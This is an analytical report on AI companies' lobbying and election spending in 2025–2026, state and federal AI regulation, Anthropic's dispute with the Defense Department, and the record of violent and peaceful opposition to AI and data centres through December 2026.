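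Companies can get access to officials without paying for it when the officials need their knowledge. In December 2025, House Democrats set up a commission on AI to develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Relying on companies for expertise can lead to capture, but it is also how a legislature would normally start to learn about an unfamiliar industry.

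Groups other than AI companies also lobby over AI. Ball warns that a powerful AI regulator would attract many that want to slow the technology down. Licensed professions, for instance, could lobby for a rule requiring one of their members to review any AI work that competes with theirs. Such a rule might protect some workers from displacement, but other people would pay more for legal or medical help.

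### Two election networks with opposite aims

Most of the AI industry's organised election spending in 2026 came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

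The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Meta has its own super PAC, which aims partly to counter regulation by the states.

The money in either network is hard to trace. Leading the Future includes a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its three main super PACs had raised only $75.8 million by July, Citation Needed reports. Unpaid pledges and money held by the non-profit could explain the difference.

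Public First is no more transparent. Its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about 94% of it from other organisations in the same network, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, claims that Anthropic's $20 million can legally fund only public education. If so, most of the donors behind this election spending are unknown.

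The laws Anthropic has supported don't fit very well with a motive of burdening its competitors, which Stigler's theory would predict. California's 2025 law on AI safety puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it costs Anthropic more than a start-up. Anthropic could still gain if customers trusted regulated companies more, or if the law prevented something stricter. Whatever the motive, the two networks spent much of their money against each other, which makes it harder for the industry as a whole to capture Congress.

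### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-sponsored a state law, the RAISE Act, that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. He wasn't close to leading the race at the time, and the publicity from the attack initially helped his campaign, according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

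Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Published totals for the AI money in the race vary widely. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. WYSU (2026) reported more than $29 million from AI and technology groups. In a May complaint to the Federal Election Commission, Campaign Legal Center (2026) mentioned only $2.4 million in advertisements attacking him.

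The totals differ mainly because reporters included different groups and because spending rose very quickly before the vote, as the filings of the two largest spenders show.

| Reported by | Think Big (Leading the Future), against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First), for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
| 9–11 June | $6.55 million | $3.90 million |
| 1 December | $8.16 million | $15.03 million |

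The middle row comes from reports filed with the election commission, Think Big (2026) and Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The final figures come from Transformer's *Think Big* and its page on Jobs and Democracy PAC. They are the most reliable because Transformer's tracker uses official filings and replaces them when a committee sends a correction. About three quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending appears to have come in the last two weeks. In a letter, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) acknowledged that the commission had questioned the timing of some of the PAC's earlier reports, so late reports may have made some early totals too low.

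Two smaller groups had spent another $2.5 million supporting Bores by 4 June, according to Transformer. The filings therefore show at least $17.5 million spent for him and $8.2 million against him. Anyone who claims that AI money defeated Bores has to explain why more than twice as much AI money did not prevent his defeat.

Lasher was already the favourite, and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. He won with 39% of the vote. On election night, he told the two AI companies associated with the networks that he would not take his "cues from either of you". Leading the Future had spent $8 million, but Lasher, also a Democrat, promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

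However, the main purpose may have been to frighten other politicians. Molly White, an independent writer who tracks the spending, argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the message to candidates deciding whether to support stricter rules mattered more. If ten members of Congress quietly dropped a bill because of what happened to Bores, the industry would have gained a good deal for its $8 million, but the election results would not show that influence.

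The attack also hurt the people behind it. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after strong protests from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Transformer lists 21 contributions to Bores from OpenAI staff, totaling $57,500. Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again. Skilled employees have some control over what an AI company's leaders do in politics because they can resign or embarrass the company, but that control would weaken if AI could replace these employees too.

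### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Counting other spending, Public First puts its total at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Both groups spent most of this money in the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. According to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News), Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought its money could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

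The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI industry's spending together with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which also uses super PACs to seek lighter regulation. Twelve of the competitive races the two industries had spent money on had results by the morning after the election. They had backed the losing side in nine of these, spending $74.7 million.

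White's figures for each race suggest that cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $69 million of the losses, including more than $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, while AI groups accounted for only about $7 million. AI groups also spent a little under $2 million on winning sides, all of it from groups that favour AI regulation. The result is therefore better evidence about the cryptocurrency industry than about AI, although AI groups also did badly in these races.

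Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates (85%) and ten of Public First's 17 (59%). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, and more than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually win. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows how misleading such totals can be. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake claimed that its side had won 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive races.

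A donation to a candidate who is sure to win can't change the result, but it may still buy goodwill. This has been unreliable so far. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, supports "federal guardrails" on AI. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, took a position closer to the network's, though he might have done so without the money.

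Public First also concentrated some of its money on people who matter to AI policy, including $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission and narrowly won her primary. If that money decided the race, it may have influenced policy more than Leading the Future's donations to dozens of members in safe seats. Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots, as Public First wants, but she may have intended to do so anyway. A donor with popular aims can still gain undue influence, so the same test for capture should apply to both networks.

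Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Public First called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the Republicans Public First backed mostly lost too, and the simplest explanation is that voters were turning against Trump's party. AI also ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance in one survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen faster than any other.

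The two networks' budgets are also small next to what a few owners spend as individuals. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI along with rocket and social-media businesses, spent more than $445 million on the election. About $224 million of this supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Nobody can say how much of this spending concerned AI, but the money could buy access to a president on any subject. By July, AI industry sources had given $42 million to Trump, according to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*.

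Even an industry that has lost an election can often stop a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one, as can a president whose veto Congress cannot override. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without those 60 votes. The industry therefore needs to keep only one party opposed. If Congress still has not passed an AI law after several years of strong public support for one, that would be better evidence of the industry's influence than anything in the election results, though not proof, because Congress also fails to pass popular laws that no rich industry opposes.

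### The campaign against state laws

Most of the industry's leaders want national AI rules to override state ones, which is called pre-emption. Their case is reasonable, because a small company may struggle to comply with 50 different laws, and California's rules can affect customers in Texas who never voted for them. There is more reason to suspect capture when companies want to remove state laws before any national ones exist.

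In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision, after Republican governors and child-safety groups had joined Democrats in opposing it. That month the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 proposed federal actions. According to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute that often criticises Trump, much of the plan echoed the arguments of industry lobbyists.

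In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state regulation, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law, not a president. The order's most immediate effect was to make states worry about lawsuits and lost funding.

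Of the episodes so far, this one looks most like capture. The president tried to do by order what the Senate had almost unanimously refused to legislate, and the industry's main lobbying groups wanted it. It also went against public opinion. In a Gallup poll that September, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the policy's unpopularity on David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's chief AI adviser, and said Sacks's interests were "fundamentally misaligned" with those of Trump's voters.

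There are explanations other than pressure from companies. Trump had promised to deregulate AI before he was elected, and many officials sincerely believe that state laws would help China catch up. Sacks warned in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession, and that risk would have given Trump his own reason to protect the industry.

### Officials, contracts and a voluntary accord

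Other officials besides Sacks had ties to the industry. Birhane and colleagues counted ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and AI companies in the articles they studied: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these cases, the official still owned a stake in a company while in office. A minister who owns shares in an AI firm gains personally from lenient rules. But a government that excluded everyone with industry experience would know less about the technology and depend more on what the companies told it.

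The government is also an increasingly important customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 a year. These prices save taxpayers money at first, but they could make departments dependent on one supplier. The companies hardly need the income at present. The full $200 million would be about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

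In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

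Birhane and colleagues include the preference for voluntary pledges among the arguments that companies use to avoid binding rules. The accord is such a pledge, and the companies probably found it much easier to accept than a law. They can still be measured against it. If an auditor reported a serious failure and the company carried on without consequences, critics would have good evidence that the accord was a substitute for regulation. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to report such a failure.

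### Laws and investigations the firms did not stop

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most expensive AI models and could have made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave cautious support to an amended version. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it was too broad and could stifle innovation. A year later he signed a milder law, also written by Wiener and endorsed by Anthropic, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

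In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $1 million before signing it in December. In both states, companies that opposed the original bill got weaker rules but failed to prevent a law. Both laws also survived President Trump's order, which he signed about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. This looks more like ordinary lobbying than control of government, although a $1 million fine would hardly deter a company worth a trillion dollars.

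The industry also failed to keep two people who worked on these laws out of Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won seats in November with support from Public First. Democrats will have the power to hold hearings and demand documents, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that technology executives will receive many subpoenas. An inquiry can expose lobbying even when the Senate doesn't have the 60 votes to pass a law.

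In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. A fully captured government would probably not start such an investigation, but some investigations end without a penalty.

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. However, the Commission has also adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act, and the EU has postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring. The companies did not prevent Europe from passing strict legislation, but their argument about red tape has helped to weaken or delay parts of it. European leaders also had their own reason to listen,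 because they worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 the American government tried to force Anthropic to change its rules for using Claude, an AI model already running on the military's classified networks. Anthropic did not allow the Defense Department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

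The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February. He threatened to cancel its contract and declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label meant mainly for companies that might let a foreign enemy sabotage American systems. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department.

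Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company illegally for expressing its views. But the label also rested on a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court. In April that court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. After these rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was still excluded from Defense Department contracts.

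The government's dispute with Anthropic shows state dominance rather than capture by a company. Anthropic seemed to have the leverage that people fear AI suppliers will gain, since the military was using its model for sensitive work. But the government did not back down when it risked losing the model, and a competitor was ready to replace it. The government's leverage was also limited. It failed to change Anthropic's rules, a judge restrained it, and Anthropic earned much more from private customers. Anthropic still grew rapidly and listed its shares in November.

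The dispute also affects how to interpret political donations. If a president can exclude a company from government work and frighten its customers, every other company has a reason to stay on good terms with him. A large donation may be an attempt to buy influence or to avoid punishment. If companies are trying to avoid punishment, heavy spending by AI companies could be a sign of weakness.

The public is not necessarily safer when the government wins such disputes. The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance and weapons that need no human to fire them, would make repression easier. A company's refusal can therefore protect citizens from the state for a while. This protection is unreliable because it depends on a few unelected executives, and a less scrupulous competitor can quickly end it by agreeing to what the company refused.

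### Capture, ordinary lobbying or state dominance

No episode so far clearly meets the test for capture, that companies' pressure changed a policy and the public lost by it.

| Episode | Result | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed ban on state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate rejected it by 99 to 1 | Lobbying that failed |
| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | The president acted without Congress | Possible capture, though he may have agreed with the industry already |
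| California and New York safety laws | Both passed in weaker forms | Ordinary lobbying, partly successful |
| Spending against Alex Bores | He lost to a candidate with similar policies | Election spending with no clear gain in policy |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies made promises that nobody can enforce | Possible capture, depending on what the auditors can do |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department | The government excluded a company that refused its terms | State dominance |

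The AI industry has had the most success where one officeholder could act alone, and the least where many legislators had to vote in public. Governors softened two state laws and vetoed another, and the president issued an order that Congress would not have passed. This is what one would expect if access to a few powerful people influenced policy more than advertising did. It also suggests that AI companies would gain more political power if presidents and governors relied less on legislatures.

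These episodes concerned the regulation of the companies' own products, not unemployment benefits, the right to strike or the right to vote. They therefore provide no direct evidence that the companies would try to deny help to displaced workers. The companies' interests may conflict more directly with those of workers once governments need a lot of money, for instance if Congress proposed a tax on AI profits to replace lost wages. Some politicians are already preparing for AI companies to ask for public money. In late October 2026, progressive members of the House introduced a resolution against any public bailout of AI companies if the investment boom collapses, although no company had a bailout proposal before Congress at the time.

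## Violence linked to AI so far, and peaceful opposition

By December 2026, many thousands of people had opposed AI peacefully and a handful had used force. The best-documented incidents of the year were a shooting, a firebombing, a night of vandalism and a mass break-in at a building site, none of which killed anyone.

### The record to December 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because it had information that a man once linked to the protest group Stop AI might want to hurt them. No attack followed. Stop AI said it had expelled the man and alerted the police.

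Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired at least 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. Gibson found a note at his door reading "No data centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a $500 million data centre in his district, a project he had publicly supported. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", according to Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026), and the FBI joined the investigation. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* reported at the time that police had not named a suspect or a motive, and no arrest appears to have followed. The note suggests that the shooter wanted people to connect the attack with the data centre, but it doesn't establish who fired or why.

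At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he also went to OpenAI's headquarters within the hour and threatened to burn it down. According to court documents reported by Fortune (2026), he had written that AI could wipe out humanity.

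Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to Courthouse News. His lawyer argued from the start that he had been in a mental-health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to Associated Press' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. As of July, no court had tested the evidence against him; the judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

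Police also looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Late on 15 September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, an AI research institute. The vandalism came hours before an AI conference that Mila had helped to organise, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby. In *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, Wilkins (2026) reports that police later released her without conditions and that the vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's building.

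The largest incident took place in Amsterdam on 6 November, when activists broke through the fence around a Microsoft data centre under construction. Some climbed a crane and others sprayed slogans on the foundations. Riot police used batons and pepper spray on about thirty people still outside, according to ANP's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). Police arrested 218 people, mostly for trespass, and accused some of damage and theft. All were free by the next afternoon, and only one spent the night in a cell, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026).

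Some press reports made these events sound worse than they were. The headline about Montreal said protesters had "ransacked" a laboratory, but police described only broken windows and graffiti (Global News, *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*). Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reported that the Amsterdam suspects faced charges of "domestic violence", almost certainly a mistranslation of *huisvredebreuk*, the Dutch word for trespass. The Amsterdam break-in also counts as political violence, but it is very different from shooting into a house with a child inside, so a total that weighted them equally would mean little.

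### What the attackers and protesters objected to

| Incident | Complaint | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson's home, April | Data centres | A note at the door, with no known suspect |
| Altman's home, April | Human extinction | Court documents, though the defence points to psychosis |
| Mila's offices, September | AI and data centres in general | Graffiti, with no motive given by police |
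| Microsoft's site, November | Power of technology firms, climate, war, surveillance, energy and housing | The protesters' own statements |

The Amsterdam protesters gave the longest explanation of their motives. Geef Tegengas, the group that broke in, blockades ports, infrastructure and building sites to campaign against fossil fuels, capitalism and military expansion, according to Європейська правда's *У Нідерландах поліція затримала до 200 осіб під час акції протесту* (2026), a Ukrainian account of German agency reporting. The group claims that the data centre will use as much energy as all of Amsterdam's households and keep new homes from connecting to the electricity grid. It also objects to Microsoft storing data for the Israeli army and the American immigration police, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*.

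In August 2025 the same group had protested over the war in Gaza by climbing onto the roof of another Dutch Microsoft data centre, after journalists reported that the centre held intercepted Palestinian phone calls (Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use*). The activists were already campaigning against Microsoft, and AI is one of several reasons they oppose it. They might well have carried out the later occupation even if Microsoft had planned to use the site only for ordinary storage.

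The Indianapolis data centre is planned for Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood that had already suffered industrial pollution, including from a lead plant. Residents had protested for months because they feared more environmental damage there. The developer, Metrobloks, replied that it had studied the noise and planned how to manage the soil, and that the project would bring jobs and tax revenue. No evidence links any of the protesting residents to the shooting.

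The police have not established what motivated the vandals who attacked Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI, so if the vandals were angry about uncontrolled AI, they attacked the offices of a prominent ally. Veilleux-Lepage's "accountability gap" would predict this kind of misdirected anger.

### Whether job losses are driving the violence

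No published evidence suggests that anyone in these four cases acted because AI had taken their work. If job losses to AI were already an important cause, we would expect the suspects to include people who had recently lost jobs, and the targets to include employers who had replaced staff with AI. The targets were instead an AI executive, a councillor, a research institute and a building site.

This evidence is limited, because nobody knows who shot at Gibson's home and the Montreal police have identified at most one of about ten vandals. People also have mixed motives. Geef Tegengas complains that the data centre will make rich people richer, and someone worried about work might agree, but that complaint is about inequality and is not evidence of job displacement. The protesters' long list of objections does not include jobs.

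Attacks on driverless taxis look more like machine-breaking, since the cars compete directly with human drivers, but the burnings in San Francisco and Los Angeles did not begin as disputes over drivers' jobs. In San Francisco in February 2024, a crowd that had gathered to celebrate the Lunar New Year burned a taxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. In Los Angeles in June 2025, people protesting immigration raids burned several more.

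Workers who objected to automation have sometimes gone on strike rather than turn to violence. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days. Pay was the main issue, but they also won a contract under which studios can't count AI as a writer or make writers use it. In October 2024 some 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days, and the contract they later won limits automation at the ports. Both disputes show that fear of displacement can lead to a negotiated settlement, though in each case employers still needed the strikers.

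Almost no evidence so far supports the claim that job losses are driving violence, and the existing attacks are not early signs of a revolt by the unemployed. Veilleux-Lepage's idea that AI gives people with different grievances a common target fits these cases better. The situation could still be dangerous if displaced workers later became a much larger group among those people.

### How much opposition is peaceful

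The two attacks in April drew far more attention than the council meetings where Americans have argued over data centres. Wu reports that residents packed town halls and organised protests from Maryland to Missouri and Oklahoma. In Indianapolis, residents filled the hearing where the commission approved the data centre. By early 2025, Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, had counted 142 groups opposing data centres in 24 states.

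These campaigns often succeed. Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition had helped to block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion by March 2025, and that it blocked or delayed a further $98 billion in the following three months. Wilkins estimates that about $130 billion of investment was at risk from such opposition in mid-August 2026. These sums are a rough guide, because they depend on the value developers announced, and a delayed project may still go ahead. Residents may also take credit for stopping a project that the developer dropped because it couldn't get enough electricity.

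Individual cases are clearer. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data-centre project. The next month, after months of local opposition, Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in Indianapolis just before the council was due to vote. Indianapolis residents therefore had recent proof that they could peacefully stop a project by one of the world's richest companies. The proposal Gibson supported was in a different neighbourhood, where the opponents lost.

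Both opponents and developers of data centres have succeeded through lawsuits. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning of land for one of the largest data-centre developments in the world because Prince William County had not given proper notice of the public hearing. In Michigan, developers sued a township that had refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The township settled, and the project went ahead. A company that can afford years of legal costs has a considerable advantage over a township with a few thousand residents, even if nobody has captured the court.

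Voters have also objected through elections. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign dominated by rising bills and the growth of data centres. These were the party's first wins for state-level office there in almost twenty years. In the 2026 midterms, many successful Democrats promised tighter control of data centres. Some politicians have gone further and proposed temporary bans on new projects. On the day of the Indianapolis shooting, Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most new data centres until November 2027, but that vote alone did not make the ban law.

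Europe has similar campaigns. The Amsterdam break-in coincided with two days of planned protests in 15 countries. *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026) describes about a dozen people outside a data centre near Berlin and around 100 outside the Polish parliament, and mentions no trouble at either. In October, more than 1,000 people from around 40 local committees had demonstrated in Milan for a moratorium and a national plan for the industry.

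Even in Amsterdam, the people who broke in were only part of the movement. The climate group Fossielvrij had planned a lawful demonstration near the site. Its website called for a pause so people could decide democratically what AI should be used for. ANP's reporter saw about 100 supporters watching from outside the fence.

### Whether redress keeps people from using force

The shooting in Indianapolis came after the residents' peaceful campaign had failed, but one case is not enough to establish that the failure caused it. Suppose residents had lost 200 of 300 disputes over data centres, and a shooting had followed one of the 300. Even if losing had no effect on violence, there would be a two-in-three chance that the shooting followed a defeat. If it did, the other 199 defeats would have passed without a shooting.

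A good test would compare many similar disputes that ended differently, including those that led to no threats or vandalism. Close votes might be best for this, because public anger is probably much the same whether a council approves or rejects a project by one vote. If threats and vandalism rose only after approvals, that would be better evidence that effective redress prevents force. Researchers would also need to compare hearings that residents considered fair with those they considered a formality, to learn whether people resented the decision itself or an unfair process.

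Amsterdam shows that partial redress may not be enough. The city imposed a moratorium on new data centres and extensions in 2025, but it did not cover a project by the American company Equinix, which had applied earlier (DutchNews.nl, 2026). It also did not stop construction at the Microsoft site, which activists occupied and blocked in June 2026. Residents who see a data centre going up may feel that a ban on future projects does not help them. The city did require Equinix to make waste heat available for nearby homes.

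Redress also appeals more to some opponents than to others. Fossielvrij asks for a democratic decision, so a public vote or a citizens' assembly might satisfy many of its supporters, even if they lost. Geef Tegengas normally uses direct action, and its spokesman Nathan Timmer promised to keep protesting until construction stopped, which suggests only victory would satisfy the group. Someone who believes AI will soon kill everyone may have even less patience with a hearing about noise and water. A ban on local data centres would not remove that fear, because companies could build the same systems elsewhere.

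Redress would therefore probably do more to keep a large movement peaceful than to stop a lone attacker. A person in a psychotic crisis may not care whether the city council can be persuaded. But residents who believe they can still win have reason to keep violent people out of their campaign, because an attack would embarrass them and help their opponents. They may also hear about a planned attack before the police do, as Stop AI's members did in 2025.

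### Protection and suspicion

The authorities have a duty to protect councillors and executives from attack, and doing so also protects other people's means of redress. If councillors voted against data centres because they feared for their children, residents who wanted the jobs would lose their fair say. Officials might also stop holding public meetings. Gibson attended a council meeting under increased security on the evening after the shooting. He said people were free to disagree with him but it was "never okay to threaten someone with violence", according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

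The harder question is how widely the police should look for the next attacker. Some of the monitoring Abrams warned data-centre opponents about may be reasonable. Officers may need to know how many people will attend a tense meeting, and they should investigate anyone who threatens a councillor. Keeping files on people because they oppose a data centre is much harder to justify.

One reason is that when very few people are dangerous, even an accurate screening method can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100,000 people attend meetings about data centres and five of them are planning violence. A method that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false suspects, so fewer than one in 200 of those flagged would be dangerous. Investigating them all would take officers away from specific threats, and some innocent people would stop attending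 meetings once they learned that the police were watching.

The legal climate in the United States adds to the concern. A presidential memorandum of September 2025 on domestic terrorism lists "anti-capitalism" among the beliefs it associates with political violence. An official could apply that label to many people who only want to tax or restrict AI companies. Since 2017, more than a dozen states have increased the penalties for trespass or damage at pipelines and other "critical infrastructure". If states extended these laws to data centres, people who climbed a fence could face years in prison. Wilkins reports that American police have already arrested scores of people who protested or defied officials at local meetings about data centres. Some may have disrupted the meetings, but arresting someone for speaking too long would do more than a lost vote to convince opponents that nobody was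 listening.

Companies can also become too closely involved in policing their opponents. When people protested against an oil pipeline in Minnesota in 2020 and 2021, its owner, Enbridge, reimbursed local police and other agencies for more than $2 million of their costs. The money came through a fund that state regulators had set up so that local taxpayers would not have to pay, but protesters saw officers paid with the company's money arresting its critics. A similar arrangement for data centres would make accusations of capture more believable, even if the company had no say over what the police did.

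Northern Ireland shows the risk of treating a whole group as suspects. In August 1971 the government began imprisoning people without trial. Almost all of the first people detained were Catholics, and some had no connection with the armed groups. The conflict killed about 30 people that year before the arrests began and about 140 afterward. The arrests did not cause all of the later deaths, because violence was already rising, but historians widely agree that the arrests helped the Irish Republican Army recruit. The response to anti-AI protest has been far less severe.

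The Dutch police took a more limited approach. They confiscated tools from people on their way to the Amsterdam protest but let them continue to the permitted area, and made arrests once people had entered the site. Almost everyone arrested was home that night. Their use of batons and pepper spray may deserve criticism, and arresting 218 people together makes it difficult to establish who damaged what. But the police were responding to a break-in rather than to opposition to data centres, and Fossielvrij remained free to campaign.

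### What a few incidents can show about a trend

The first of the two attacks in April 2026 probably did not inspire the second, although they came within five days and looked like the start of a wave. According to the police records that Maxwell describes, Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day of the shooting in Indianapolis. He had probably planned his trip from Texas before he could have heard about the shooting.

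There are also too few incidents to establish a trend, though the risk may have risen sharply. Excluding the Amsterdam break-in leaves three incidents in 2026. Even if there were no comparable ones in 2025, the difference could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, each incident would have been equally likely to fall in either, and all three would have fallen in 2026 one time in eight. Using a standard 95% interval for rare, independent events, three incidents in a year are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 a year.

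American political violence was also becoming more common for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2025, the US Capitol Police investigated 14,938 worrying statements, threats and other acts directed at members of Congress, their families and staff, up 58% from 9,474 in 2024. When more people are ready to threaten politicians, some will do so over whatever is in the news. An increase in attacks over AI would therefore be informative only if it exceeded the increase in attacks over other subjects.

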